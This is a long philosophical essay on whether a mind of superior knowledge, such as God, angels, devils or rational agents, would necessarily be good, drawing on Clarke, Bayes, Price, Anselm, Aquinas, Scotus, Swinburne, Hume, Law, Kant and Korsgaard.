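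The first conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because people often do harm without any motive to. An engineer who floods a valley to make a reservoir harms the birds that nest there without wishing to. A self-sufficient being with some purpose other than its creatures' happiness might ruin them in the same way. Bayes makes this complaint about Balguy's God, who values order and beauty as well as happiness. He says that if we can't tell how far those other purposes interfere with our happiness, we can't be sure they won't destroy it entirely.

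Bayes therefore tries to show that a wise being would have no such purposes. For his solitary being, which has only its own happiness to consider, an action that leaves that happiness unchanged is the same as no action at all. He then applies this to everyone, arguing that an action that makes nobody happier or less happy is indifferent, and that a person who chose to spend his time on such actions would be "something beneath the character of a fool". Actions that only cause misery are, in his view, always bad, and only a malicious or mistaken being could choose them.

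A being whose happiness is already complete has no reason to do anything for its own sake, because nothing it does could make it happier. If the happiness of others gives it no reason either, it has no reason to act at all. It would do no harm and no good, and we could hardly call it wicked or kind. So if a self-sufficient being does act, it must care about something besides itself. Bayes thought that God's making creatures capable of great happiness showed that God cares about their happiness. He inferred this from what God has done, and nobody could have inferred it from God's wisdom and independence alone.

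Bayes's claim that only happiness can matter is also open to doubt. Suppose a mathematician, alone on an island with no hope of rescue, spends her last months miserably working on a proof that nobody will ever read. Bayes would have to call her a fool, but many people would think she had found something worth doing. If she had, a being with no needs might likewise care about mathematics, beauty, or things we have never thought of, and its lack of needs would not ensure that its purposes were kind.

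### The fall of the angels

Medieval theologians had to explain how a mind far superior to ours could do wrong, because Christian tradition held that God created all the angels good and that some then rebelled. Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, which became the standard theology textbook in the thirteenth century, teaches that Lucifer, the highest angel, sinned first and that others followed him.

Tobias Hoffmann's *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* explains why the angels' fall became so difficult to account for once scholars had rediscovered Aristotle. Aristotle blamed wrongdoing on ignorance of the good, passion or bad habits, and the angels had none of these before they fell. Their choice came from thinking and willing alone, so it was an ideal test of theories about how intellect and will are related. The problem doesn't depend on whether angels exist, since the theologians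 also asked whether such a fall was possible.

Hoffmann broadly divides their answers into intellectualist ones, which explain free action mainly by the intellect, and voluntarist ones, which explain it mainly by the will. Both terms have a different sense in the dispute about Clarke.

*Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil* (Wood, 2015) sets out the argument of Anselm's late eleventh-century dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil*. God gave every angel two basic inclinations, one towards justice and one towards its own benefit. He also offered every angel the gift of perseverance, which would have kept it good, and every angel wanted it. But the devil wanted another good more, and he could not have both. Anselm doesn't say what this other good was, but he says it was a real good that God later gave to the angels who had stayed loyal. So the devil did wrong by taking something good against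 God's will.

Anselm holds that neither inclination forced the devil's choice, and that the devil chose as he did "simply because he willed it."

Anselm did place one limit on what the angels knew. They knew they would deserve punishment if they sinned, but could not have known that God would actually punish them. Anselm thought that if the devil had been certain of punishment, he could not have chosen to make himself wretched. More knowledge would then have prevented the sin, which a rationalist might welcome, but it would have done so by frightening the devil. He already knew that his act was unjust, and this knowledge did not stop him.

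Wood thinks Anselm has explained how the devil's choice could be free, but not how it could have made sense to him. If a man took a very nice piece of cake over a fortune, hearing that he wanted the cake wouldn't tell us why he preferred it. Wood represents how strongly the angels desired each good with indifference curves, which economists use to plot the combinations of two goods that someone finds equally attractive. God sets the shape of the curves at creation. If God made the angels strongly prefer perseverance, the fall looks irrational, and if God made them prefer the forbidden good, God seems partly to blame for the fall. Wood's need for the curves matters for the rationalist because two angels could agree about what each good was and still differ in how much of one they would give up for the other.

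Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, gave the intellect a larger role in the explanation. *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, from his *Summa Theologiae*, distinguishes two ways of sinning. A person may choose something bad in itself, as an adulterer does. This always involves some error caused by passion or habit, so no unfallen angel could sin in this way. A person may also choose something good without following the rule that applies to it, like someone who prays but disregards the Church's prescribed order. This requires no false belief, only a failure to consider something one should have. Aquinas thought the devil sinned in the second way.

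Aquinas thought the devil wanted complete happiness, which was a proper thing to want, but wanted to reach it by his own power when he could only receive it from God. In Aquinas's view, the devil did not try to become God's equal, because he knew this was impossible. He also would not have wanted to, since no creature, not even a donkey offered the chance to be a horse, wants to become a higher kind of thing and so cease to exist.

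It is hard to see why such a powerful intellect would fail to consider something so important. Wood discusses a modern version of this account by Scott MacDonald, who argues that the failure needs no explanation because not attending to something isn't an act. His example is a father who goes for coffee with a colleague, forgetting that he agreed to take his children to the park. Wood answers that we accept such lapses when little is at stake. If a regular visitor to the Louvre tried to steal the *Mona Lisa*, nobody would believe he had just happened not to think about the guards.

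Aquinas can reply that the angel's failure was itself free. Hoffmann defends this reading in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, where every angel acted for a reason, but nothing fully explains why some acted on an adequate reason and others on an inadequate one. The reply makes the angel responsible for the fall, but it also means that the intellect's inattention no longer fully explains it, because the angel could have paid attention.

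In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says that the first angel to sin was probably the highest of all, since he would not have taken his own goodness as his final end unless it had been very great. If so, his excellence exposed him to a temptation that lesser angels escaped. This is awkward for Price, who held that goodness rises with knowledge and perfection. Price could answer that the angel's view of his own merits had grown more than his view of the rule of right, but that would mean a mind can improve greatly and become more likely to do wrong.

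John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308, located the fault in the will. In *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, part of the revised version of his lectures on Lombard, he asks whether the will must enjoy the final end once the intellect has grasped it, and answers that it need not. An angel could therefore see that God is the highest good and still not love God as it should.

Scotus used Anselm's two inclinations to explain how this happened. According to Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare's *God's Command*, Scotus thought that Lucifer began by loving union with God, which is good even though it refers to oneself, and came to love it immoderately as his own advantage. Lucifer should have let the inclination to justice restrain this love, but he did not. In this account, he could have done this without forgetting or misjudging anything.

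Scotus also discusses an imaginary angel from Anselm's dialogue that is inclined to its own advantage but not to justice. He thought that this angel would pursue its advantage as inevitably as an animal follows its appetite. Nobody could blame it, because it couldn't hold itself back, and in that sense it would be incapable of sin, but it would still take whatever it could get. A proof that a mind cannot sin therefore gives little assurance to those who have to live with it, unless the proof also shows that the mind cares about justice.

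Each side had a serious objection to the other. If a wicked choice results from a failure of the intellect, it seems to be a mistake, and we don't usually blame people for mistakes they couldn't help. If the will can reject what the intellect judges best, nothing seems to explain why it ever does. Hoffmann finds that none of the medieval thinkers he studies traced an evil choice entirely to a failure of knowledge, though most believed the sinner's knowledge also failed in some way. They had theological reasons for accepting that angels fell, so their agreement is no evidence that a superior mind would be likely to go wrong. Still, generations of thinkers who believed in minds with excellent knowledge and no bodily passions found no way for knowledge alone to guarantee goodness.

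### What Clarke conceded about creatures

Clarke could accept the story of the angel's fall without giving up premise 4. Anselm, Aquinas and Scotus all describe an angel who wanted a good he did not yet have, or wanted to have it on his own terms. A being that already has every good has no such good left to seek.

Aquinas had a different reason for thinking that God cannot sin. He says that a craftsman whose hand was itself the rule for engraving could never engrave wrongly. Every creature's will has to follow a rule outside itself and may fail to, whereas God's will is its own rule. Clarke could not use this argument, because he held that fitness does not depend on anyone's will, including God's. He was probably better off without it, because if the hand sets the standard, whatever it engraves is correct, and we learn nothing about what it will engrave.

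Because of the fall, Clarke's argument applies only to God. He had in effect admitted this when he conceded that probably no creature is strictly incapable of sin. Some people had concluded that liberty must therefore be a defect. Clarke answered that by the same reasoning a stone would be more excellent than a man, because a stone cannot make itself miserable. But he held that even the good angels need God to keep temptation away from them.

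Any finite mind, however superior, lacks some things and depends on others, and it can still gain or lose. Learning doesn't always reduce what it could gain or lose, and may increase it. For example, a general with a better map can see more towns worth taking. Clarke's proof therefore doesn't show that a mind merely much wiser than ours would do right, even if all four of his premises are true.

His theory of the will has the same consequence. In a passage that Wolf quotes, he told the freethinker Anthony Collins that action might always follow judgement without any necessary connection between them. God, who has no rival motives, always acts on his judgement. A creature has the same kind of freedom but does have rival motives, so it might follow its judgement for a very long time and then depart from it.

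### Swinburne's perfectly free being

Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, gave the argument a modern form in *The Coherence of Theism* (1977). Where Clarke speaks of a being without needs, Swinburne speaks of a perfectly free one, meaning a being whose choices no outside cause or non-rational desire influences. His argument has four main steps:

1. To believe that an action is good is to see a reason for doing it, and seeing a reason brings some inclination to act.
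2. If someone believes that one action is better overall than another and still does the worse one, something other than reasons, such as a craving, must have influenced the choice.
3. Nothing of that sort influences a perfectly free being, so it always does what it believes to be best, if there is a best action.
4. There are truths about which actions are morally good, and an omniscient being knows them.

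It follows that a perfectly free and omniscient being never does anything bad. It does the best action whenever there is one. If several actions are equally best, it may choose any of them, and if there is always a better action, it will do something good.

Swinburne fills two of the gaps in Clarke's version. Clarke asserted that knowledge directs the will, and Swinburne's account of reasons would explain why. Swinburne also argues that a being without wants would still act, because it would see that the happiness of others is good, and this would be reason enough. But like Clarke, he needs more than knowledge to guarantee goodness. Human beings and angels have desires that they did not choose and that don't always respond to reasons, so a finite mind could know every moral truth and still fail at the third step.

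J. L. Mackie published a general argument against the fourth step in the same year, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*. He argued that an objective value would have to move anyone who knew about it, whatever they wanted. Nothing else we know of is like this, so he concluded that there are no objective values. If he is right, an omniscient being would know that there are none. Swinburne defends moral truth by appealing to judgements that seem impossible to doubt, such as that the Nazi genocide was wrong. This is persuasive up to a point, but Mackie also condemned such things and denied only that in condemning them we report an objective fact.

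Externalists reject the first step of Swinburne's argument because they think someone can recognise a moral reason and feel no inclination to act on it. Swinburne holds that a person who called an action the best thing to do, but saw no reason to do it, would not have understood the words. This is the same disagreement as in the dispute over the amoralist, so his argument can be no stronger than the internalist's case there.

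Scotus would object to the second step. He believed that the will can decline what the intellect judges best even when no craving pushes it to. If so, freeing a mind from outside influences would not ensure that it chose the best, and might give it more room to choose otherwise. Swinburne can reply that it is unintelligible for an agent to choose an option he sees is worse and feels no pull towards. Wood's example of the fortune and the cake supports him. Anselm's devil, though, had a reason for his choice, since what he chose was a real good and would have benefited him. The reason was just worse than the one he rejected. Scotus and Swinburne disagree about whether a free agent can act on the worse of two reasons with nothing further to explain it, and the medieval debate didn't settle the question.

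A being free of what Swinburne calls non-rational influences would lack greed and fear, but it would also lack spontaneous affection, because a fondness for other people that doesn't rest on a judgement of value is just as non-rational as a fondness for drink. It would do good because it judged it good, which is what Balguy meant by rectitude. Bayes had already objected that if creatures learned that the good they received came from no real kindness, they might admire their benefactor's constancy but would feel neither love nor gratitude. This objection may not matter to someone who only wants to know how the being will behave.

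Wes Morriston argued in 2001 that a God who cannot do evil, as Swinburne describes, lacks a power that ordinary people have, and so is not omnipotent. T. J. Mawson replied the following year that being able to do evil is a liability, not a power. Clarke had given a similar answer, that being unable to do what is not an object of power does not reduce God's power. Even if Morriston is right, his objection doesn't affect the step from knowledge to goodness, because someone could accept it and conclude that a perfectly good being is slightly less than all-powerful.

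Suppose that for every world God could create, there is a better one. Swinburne says that God would then do something good and would not be at fault for failing to do the best, since nobody can do what is logically impossible. In *Can God Be Free?* (2004), William Rowe accepts that God may not be at fault, but argues that a being who created a better world would have been a better being, so no creator could be perfectly good. If a man could write a cheque to a hospital for any sum, at no cost to himself, we couldn't blame him for not writing the largest possible sum, because there isn't one, but we wouldn't call him perfectly generous if he wrote it for five pounds.

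## What a perfect mind's goodness would consist of, and whether the world shows it

Rowe compares a creator to a donor and judges both by how much good they do. Even if Clarke's proof succeeds and an infinite mind always does what is fittest, its creatures wouldn't know what to expect from it unless they knew what fitness requires. Fitness might require something besides making them happy, and Balguy thought it probably does in *Divine rectitude* (1730).

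### Balguy, Bayes and Grove

Balguy, who reduced all God's moral perfections to rectitude, saw nothing absurd in supposing that God has "various ends and designs of which we have not the least conception". He thought one end we can conceive of is the order and beauty of the universe. In his view, if God had made creatures more equal in their powers, instead of ranking them on a long scale, there would probably have been more happiness but less harmony.

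Bayes, who complained that we cannot predict from God's rectitude alone how he will treat us, tried to show in *Divine Benevolence* that happiness is God's only aim. He began with beauty, answering Balguy's argument that if beauty exists only for those who perceive it, nature's elaborate arrangement is wasted work and chaos would have done as well. Bayes replied that the arrangement is useful, and that the finest art in nature is inside animals and plants, where the only beauty we see is that of a contrivance that works.

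He also denied that order and proportion make a thing beautiful. Stones thrown in a heap have proportions as real as those of stones carefully laid out. An ugly face may differ from a beautiful one only in having too long a nose, and nobody can show that it has less proportion. People find certain proportions pleasing without knowing why, so they have no reason to think that God likes the same ones.

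This is a good reply to Balguy's claim that beauty is a perfection in objects themselves. But if we can't tell what pleases an infinite mind, we also can't tell whether our happiness is the only thing that pleases it. Balguy had already allowed that God may have ends we cannot conceive, and Bayes's examples do not rule that out. Bayes needs his more general claim, that only happiness can matter to a wise being, to do so.

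The two men also disagreed about how God would treat particular people. Balguy imagined a universe with only one moral agent, who is wicked and beyond reform. He thought God would punish this agent in proportion to his crimes, although punishment could neither improve him nor deter anyone else. Bayes thought the only reason to punish is to discourage wrongdoing, and that inflicting pain for no good end is "acting a mischievous and ill-natured part". He added that if deserving punishment were always a sufficient reason to punish, God could never pardon anyone.

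Balguy also believed that God could not fittingly give perfect happiness to creatures who had never faced temptation, because they would have done nothing to merit it. Bayes replied that God could make creatures who saw the connection between virtue and their own interest as plainly as we see the connection between eating and living. They would be no more likely to sin than a sane man is to put his hand in a fire for no reason. He thought such creatures would deserve esteem for their good dispositions, however they acquired them. The kind of goodness a perfect mind has therefore matters to sinners and to anyone hoping for heaven.

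Balguy's best objection was that a God who cared only about happiness would have produced as much of it as possible, always and everywhere, which God plainly has not done. Bayes answered that "the greatest possible happiness" is as meaningless as "the greatest possible triangle". However much happiness God created, there could always have been more, so nobody can complain that God stopped at one amount rather than another. He concluded that God's goodness is a kind affection towards God's creatures, which inclines God to give the universe as much happiness as it can hold, though God decides how much it can hold.

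This answer weakens Bayes's position. A maker could give its creatures a very small capacity for happiness, fill it, and still count as perfectly benevolent. Bayes also held that God cares about the general happiness and harms particular people only for a greater or more general benefit. A man with a painful illness therefore can't infer from God's benevolence that he will recover, since his suffering may benefit others in some way he can't see. We can learn more about God's aims from Bayes's principle than from Balguy's, but little about our own prospects.

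Henry Grove, a dissenting minister from Taunton, published a third view anonymously in 1734. His *Wisdom the first spring of action in the deity* argues that it is absurd to think of God as moved by natural inclinations, and equally absurd to credit God with unbounded liberty. The first criticism applies to benevolence if, as Balguy thought, benevolence is an inclination like parental fondness. In a note on Bayes's life, the statistician G. A. Barnard sums up the dispute by saying that Balguy traced God's actions to rectitude and Grove traced them to wisdom, while Bayes thought the chief end of those actions was the happiness of creatures.

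Grove's view avoids suggesting that feelings drive God as hunger drives an animal. But if wisdom is only skill in choosing means, the end must come from somewhere else. If wisdom includes knowing which ends are worth having, then acting from wisdom is very close to acting according to the fitness of things. This may be why Balguy, according to the biographical dictionary entry *Grove, Henry*, criticised parts of the tract but granted that it was full of sound reasoning.

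### When rectitude and happiness conflict

Price admired Bayes but sided with Balguy on which principle comes first. In chapter 10 of the *Review*, he says God created and governs the world for the sake of happiness, and probably for that alone. God could not have created anyone out of justice or truthfulness, because these are ways of treating beings who already exist. But Price's God pursues happiness because it is right to do so, and only in ways that are right, and would choose rectitude if the two ever conflicted. God therefore prefers the happiness of the virtuous to that of the wicked, and would not deceive people even to make them happier.

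Bayes thought that creatures can trust God only if God is benevolent, but Price's example of deception implies that benevolence alone isn't enough for trust. Price points out that a lie is often the quickest way to a good result. If lying is wrong only when it has bad consequences, we can't rule out that God governs us by general deception, because we can't survey all the consequences. A patient whose doctor cares only about her comfort has reason to doubt him when he says she is getting better. She could rely more on a doctor who also thought it wrong to lie, though he might sometimes make her less happy.

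Neither benevolence nor rectitude in God would give creatures complete assurance. Benevolence suggests that things will go well for them on the whole, but not that God will tell them the truth. If truthfulness is always fitting, rectitude would make God's word reliable, but God might never promise them anything.

Mark Murphy separates perfection from benevolence more sharply in *God's Own Ethics* (2017). He argues that the welfare of creatures gives an absolutely perfect being, one with every perfection to the highest possible degree, justifying reasons to promote it but not requiring ones. A requiring reason makes it irrational not to act unless there is some reason against acting. A justifying reason makes an action sensible without making it irrational to do something else. For example, the quality of a novel gives someone a justifying reason to read it tonight, but going for a walk instead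 would not be a mistake.

Murphy thinks that human beings have requiring reasons to help one another, but that these reasons come from facts about human beings, such as their shared nature and their dependence on each other. A perfect being isn't human and depends on nobody. It is also complete without any creatures, so it need not create them for the sake of the good they would enjoy. Murphy does hold that a perfect being would never intend evil, though it could allow a creature to suffer as a side effect of something else.

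Parents may have a strong obligation to feed their child even if they had no obligation to have one. Bayes similarly said that God's goodness did not oblige him to create but inclines him to make existing creatures happy. So a perfect being's freedom not to create doesn't show that it could neglect its creatures once they exist. Murphy needs the further claim that human reasons for helping others don't apply to such a being. Price would deny this, because he thought happiness is worth promoting no matter who has it or who can give it.

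If Murphy is right, suffering is not evidence against the existence of a perfect being, because perfection doesn't imply that such a being would prevent suffering. But it also doesn't imply that the being will help us. Murphy thinks God may have freely chosen to love creatures and look after them. If so, we could learn this only from what God has done or said.

### Inferring a maker's character from its works

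Bayes thought that what God has done is enough to show that God is good. In *Divine Benevolence*, he argues that God must have provided so plentifully for creatures' happiness either to make them happy, to make them miserable, or for no purpose. He rules out the last because he counts an action that affects nobody's happiness as no action. He rules out the second because nothing in our minds or in how things appear gives us reason to suspect it. He admits that some facts are hard to reconcile with perfect goodness, but says these usually turn out to be effects of general laws that do more good than harm.

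His list leaves out a maker with purposes of its own. Balguy's God, for example, might provide food and sunlight because the arrangement is beautiful, with creatures' enjoyment of them only incidental. The list also leaves out mixed purposes, like those of a landowner who stocks a wood with pheasants, provides amply for their happiness by feeding them all summer, and shoots them in autumn.

Hutcheson argued that a benevolent maker would probably give its creatures a moral sense, so our having one is evidence that our maker is benevolent. Bayes argued similarly that nothing protects the general happiness better than a disposition to enjoy being kind, and that a maker with no concern for its creatures would not have attached the highest pleasures to kind actions.

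In *Letter to Francis Hutcheson, March 16, 1740 (extract)*, edited by Dorothy Coleman, Hume concluded that morality "regards only human Nature & human life". He was preparing the third volume of the *Treatise* with Hutcheson's advice, and he wished he could avoid this conclusion, which he drew from their shared view that morality comes from sentiment. Morality would be the same for all rational beings if reason determined it, but if it depends on sentiment, only experience can show that two kinds of being have the same sentiments, and we have no experience of superior beings. Hume suggested that superior beings gave us moral feelings for the conduct of life, just as they gave us bodily sensations that they do not have themselves.

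Hume's letter is a good answer to the argument that God must approve of kindness because we do. But Hutcheson's argument does not require God to share our feelings. If someone installs a smoke alarm in a nursery, we can infer that he wanted the children to be safe, even if he cannot hear it. Hume himself says that superior beings gave us these sentiments for a purpose.

The moral sense could show that our maker wanted us to live together peacefully without showing why. Similarly, a farmer may breed cattle to be gentle with one another because he wants a herd that is easy to manage, and we can learn little from their gentleness about how he will treat them. Hutcheson would need further evidence that the maker wanted us to live peacefully for our own sake, and he could get it only from how the rest of the world affects us.

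### Hume's four hypotheses

In Part XI of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, the sceptic Philo compares the world to a house whose windows, doors, passages and stairs cause noise, confusion, darkness and extremes of heat and cold. The architect might protest that changing any one feature would have made things worse. Philo says we would still blame him, because a better architect could have planned the whole house better.

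Philo then names four causes of most natural suffering, none of which seems necessary to him. Pain drives animals to act, though a decline in pleasure might have been enough. General laws operate even when they hurt someone. Nature gives each species barely enough strength and skill to survive. The parts of the world easily run to excess, as when rain that should water crops drowns them. Philo also has an answer to Bayes's defence of general laws. A being that knew the hidden workings of the universe could give a fair wind to every fleet on a useful errand without anyone noticing a break in the regular course of nature.

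Philo doesn't say that these facts disprove God's goodness. Someone who was already sure of it could suppose that there are good reasons for them which we cannot see. But a person who has to infer the maker's character from the world has no right to that supposition. Philo sets out four hypotheses about the first causes of the universe:

| Hypothesis | Philo's verdict |
|---|---|
| They are perfectly good | A mixture of good and ill cannot prove it |
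| They are perfectly malicious | A mixture of good and ill cannot prove it |
| They are opposed, some good and some malicious | The steadiness of general laws tells against it |
| They are neither good nor malicious | By far the most probable |

Philo objects to the third hypothesis that two powers fighting over the world would interrupt each other's work, whereas gravity acts on everyone in the same way every day. This is reasonable if there are two powers, but one maker might have mixed aims. Balguy's God would establish regular laws for the sake of order and also care about happiness, but sometimes sacrifice it. The resulting world would have steady laws and a mixture of pleasure and pain, which is what Philo observes. So the evidence doesn't clearly favour his fourth hypothesis over a God whose goodness is rectitude. It does count against a maker of unlimited power who cares only about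 happiness, unless that maker has unknown reasons for allowing misery.

Price had already admitted in 1758 that effects alone may not prove God's goodness. He thought that order could come only from a designing mind, but that happiness might come from a selfish, capricious or even malicious one. He fairly presented the sceptic's argument that we see only a tiny part of the universe for a moment, and that for all we know its maker arranged the pleasant part to make later disappointment sharper.

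He replies that we should judge the parts of the universe we can't see by the parts we can. If a kind maker and an unkind one are equally credible at first, the signs of kindness around us should lead us to favor the kind one. He thinks the size of the universe even strengthens this argument, because the larger and more miserable the whole is, the less likely we were to find ourselves in one of the few good parts.

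Bayes' theorem can make this exact. Suppose that a kind maker would make nine regions in ten pleasant and an unkind one would make one in ten pleasant. Someone who starts with even odds and observes a pleasant region should put the probability of a kind maker at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent. But a maker who was planning to disappoint us would make every region pleasant at first. Against that rival, again from even odds, the probability of a kind maker is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47 per cent, so the pleasant surroundings don't support the belief in a kind maker. Price could fairly say that such a specific plan deserves less than even odds at the start, but he would be judging that before looking at the evidence, and the evidence would not confirm it.

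The calculation also assumes that our region is pleasant. Price knew it would not much move people with a gloomier view of human life. He replied that health is the natural state of living things, that disease is a departure from it, and that nothing in nature produces ill as its proper result. Wasps whose young feed on living caterpillars seem to be a counterexample, since injuring the caterpillar is a normal part of how they reproduce.

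### A character without grounds

Price had another argument, which he thought made the evidence less important. It is meant to show that if Hutcheson and Hume were right about morality, a necessary being could not have a character of any kind:

1. Whatever God is, God is necessarily.
2. If no end is better in itself than any other, nothing in the ends explains why God would prefer happiness to misery, or misery to happiness.
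3. A kind God and a cruel one would then be equally possible, so God could not be either of them necessarily.
4. God would therefore have no determinate character.
5. But God created the world and runs it with uniformity and wisdom, which shows that God has some character.

Price concludes that some ends are better in themselves than others. He can then say that God prefers happiness because it is better, and that God's goodness is as necessary as the truth it rests on.

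The third step is doubtful. Even if nothing about happiness explains why God prefers it, the preference might belong to God's nature and need no outside explanation. Price thinks that some things, such as space and duration, exist necessarily and have no cause, so he would have to show why a preference can't be like them. His opponents could also accept his fourth step in part, since a being with no preference between happiness and misery is close to what Philo thinks most probable.

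The fifth step is somewhat difficult for Philo, because a maker with no preferences would presumably have made nothing, or made things at random. But the character that Price finds in the world appears in its regularity. If the argument works, this regularity is evidence that order is better than chaos, a conclusion Balguy would have welcomed. It doesn't show that kindness is better than cruelty. To establish that, Price has to return to what he believes the understanding perceives directly.

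Even if happiness is better, the argument also needs Clarke's assumption in premise 3 that knowing what is better moves a mind to choose it.

### The evil-god challenge

Stephen Law revived the comparison with a malicious maker in *The Evil-God Challenge* (2010). He asks readers to imagine a creator who is all-powerful, all-knowing and supremely evil. Nearly everyone thinks no such being exists, and an obvious reason is that the world contains too much love, laughter and beauty. But most believers in a good God do not think the world's suffering rules out their own view. Law asks them to explain why believing in a good God is much more reasonable than believing in an evil one.

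Believers usually say that God has reasons to permit suffering, and Law shows how to reverse many of these reasons. Believers often say that God allows cruelty because free will is valuable and free people sometimes misuse it. An evil god could allow kindness because only freely chosen cruelty is truly wicked, and free people sometimes choose to be kind. Pain is said to give us the chance to be brave, and an evil god could similarly allow wealth because it gives us the chance to be envious. He could let parents love their children so that they can grieve, and give us youth and health so that decline is harder to bear. Price's sceptic had already imagined an explanation of this kind when he feared that present happiness is preparation for disappointment.

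Law thinks the reversed explanations are absurd and the originals are no better. He isn't arguing that an evil god exists. The comparison may not be exact at every point. For instance, someone could hold that the world contains much more good than evil, which would favour a good maker. Even then, one would expect unlimited power and perfect kindness to produce something better than a mostly happy world, and Law could ask why the remaining misery counts for so little.

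One reply is that an evil god is impossible. In a 1997 article, Charles Daniels argued, in the tradition of Socrates, that people always do what they judge to be good. Even a smoker who thinks smoking is bad still lights a cigarette because he judges that smoking this one now would be good. People therefore do wrong only when they are mistaken, and a being that knows everything makes no mistakes. If Daniels is right, believers can reject an evil god without looking at the world.

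Law answers that "good" has two meanings here. Whatever someone chooses on purpose is good in the sense that he is aiming at it, but he may know that it is morally bad. Price gives Daniels some support in chapter 9 of the *Review*, where he says that no being capable of reasoning could do something because it is wrong, since that would treat a reason against an action as a reason for it. But an evil god could cause misery because it enjoys misery, as some people enjoy bullfights, and not because causing it is wrong. It could know that it is doing wrong without being moved by the knowledge. To rule this out, Daniels needs to show that a mind free from error always does what it knows is right.

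Law adds that the challenge would remain even if Daniels could show that a supremely evil being is impossible. Someone who had never heard Daniels's argument could still look at the amount of love and laughter in the world and reasonably conclude that no such being made it. If observation is enough for that conclusion, believers have to explain why the amount of suffering isn't enough to rule out a supremely good creator.

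## Whether fully rational minds would all reach the same values

Clarke and Price thought that a mind free from error does what is right because it perceives truths, independent of itself, about which actions are fitting. Hume asked why perceiving these truths should move it to act. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) instead tried to find the moral law in the rational will. If he succeeded, any mind that acts for reasons is committed to morality, whatever it wants.

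### Kant's law for every rational being

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that a moral law must hold for all rational beings, so we can't derive it from human feelings. He thinks anyone who acts deliberately acts on a maxim, a personal rule about what to do and why. The basic moral law, which he calls the categorical imperative, is to act only on maxims that one could will as laws for everyone.

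One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not borrow money by making one. So he can't will his maxim as a universal law. An angel could apply this test as well as a human could. But the man might see that his maxim fails it and borrow the money anyway, so Kant also has to show that a rational will is committed to the test.

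Kant calls a will that by its nature always agrees with the moral law a holy will, and he thinks God has one. The law applies to a holy will but does not command it, and the word "ought" is out of place, because such a will already wants what the law requires. Similarly, the rules of English grammar apply to both native speakers and learners, but only learners have to remind themselves to follow them. Human beings experience the moral law as a command because they have needs and inclinations that can conflict with it.

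Kant did not expect any finite mind, however intelligent, to have a holy will. At most, it could keep improving without end. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he allows that the most rational being in the world might use its reason only to satisfy its inclinations and never suspect that there is a moral law. So when he says that the law binds every rational being, he must mean every being whose reason can move it to act without help from inclination, an ability that great skill in reasoning does not guarantee.

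### The nation of devils

Kant also separates prudence from morality in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He says that even devils could live together in a properly organised state if they had understanding. Each devil needs laws for his own protection but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions. Prudence, which for Kant is skill in pursuing one's own happiness, is enough to make them obey the law without making them morally good.

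William Clohesy suggested that the devils in such a state can only calculate, and that a patient lawgiver would have to provide their constitution. Gehad Marcon Bark, in *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?* (2025), objects that these devils would break a law whenever they had the slightest prospect of getting away with it, so the lawgiver would have to be almost as all-knowing and all-powerful as God. A superior mind living under human laws would know more than the people enforcing them, so its good conduct might show only that it had not yet seen a safe opportunity to break the law.

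Bark also argues that a being that could only calculate would not be evil. Kant observed that a doctor and a poisoner may rely on the same knowledge of a drug. A being that could only calculate could work out the dose for either purpose but could not ask whether the purpose was good. It would be blameless but dangerous, like the angel Scotus described, which is inclined only to its own advantage. Bark concludes that real devils must be able to choose their ends and must make self-interest their principle. In Kant's view, the moral law binds such devils, and they disobey it.

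### Korsgaard's argument for valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in Kant's tradition, argues that a mind that reflects far enough cannot stop at self-interest. She imagines a lawyer whose client has left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. Nobody else knows about it, and the lawyer could easily suppress it.

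She would hate herself for doing so. But she has read Hume, and believes that people disapprove of injustice because it usually does harm, whereas this injustice would do good. Once she understands where her disapproval comes from, she no longer thinks it a good reason, and she would get rid of it if she could. In her case, more knowledge weakens a moral motive, and a superior mind that understood the causes of all its feelings might have the same trouble with every one of them. Korsgaard's remedy is to question each motive in this way and see what survives. Her argument has six steps:

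1. A reflective mind can notice a desire without acting on it, so it has to ask whether the desire is a reason to act.
2. To answer, it needs a principle that it accepts as its own law, since otherwise something outside it would be in charge.
3. Which principle it accepts depends on its practical identity, the description under which it values itself, such as being a mother or a doctor.
4. It could give up any one of these identities, but it must have some identity of this kind, or nothing would count as a reason for it.
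5. If it sees this and still acts for reasons, it must value being the sort of creature that needs such an identity. Korsgaard calls this valuing one's humanity.
6. Reasons are public and not private, so it must value humanity in others too.

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard restates the fifth step. She says that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express "the value we necessarily place upon ourselves".

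Korsgaard admits that the first two steps of her argument don't lead to morality. An egoist also has a law, which covers the interests of his own life, and so does someone who treats every passing desire as a reason. The later steps have to rule out both.

The fifth step is doubtful, because something can give other things a status without having it itself. A notary's stamp makes a document legally valid without making the notary legally valid. Similarly, my choosing a goal might make it worth pursuing without making me worth anything. Korsgaard could answer that someone who thought herself worthless would have no reason to take her own choices seriously. That seems true of some people in despair, but a fanatic may think that his cause matters enormously and that he doesn't matter at all.

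Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone does not establish the sixth step. I can agree that your humanity gives you reasons, as mine gives me reasons, without sharing yours. Price had the same difficulty in getting from one's own happiness to everyone's. Korsgaard's answer draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that only its speaker could ever understand. She thinks that reasons, like meanings, belong to a space that people share. If a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it, he can't hear the question as mere noise. He realises that he would resent such treatment and think his tormentor ought to stop. Since he would be making this demand simply as a person, he has to admit that you can make it too.

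This describes how decent people respond when someone appeals to them, but a person can understand an appeal without giving in to it. An interrogator can understand his prisoner's pleas and use them to learn what hurts most. He may admit that if their roles were reversed, he would plead too, and would expect the prisoner to ignore him. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that other people must be able to understand my reasons, not that they must act on them.

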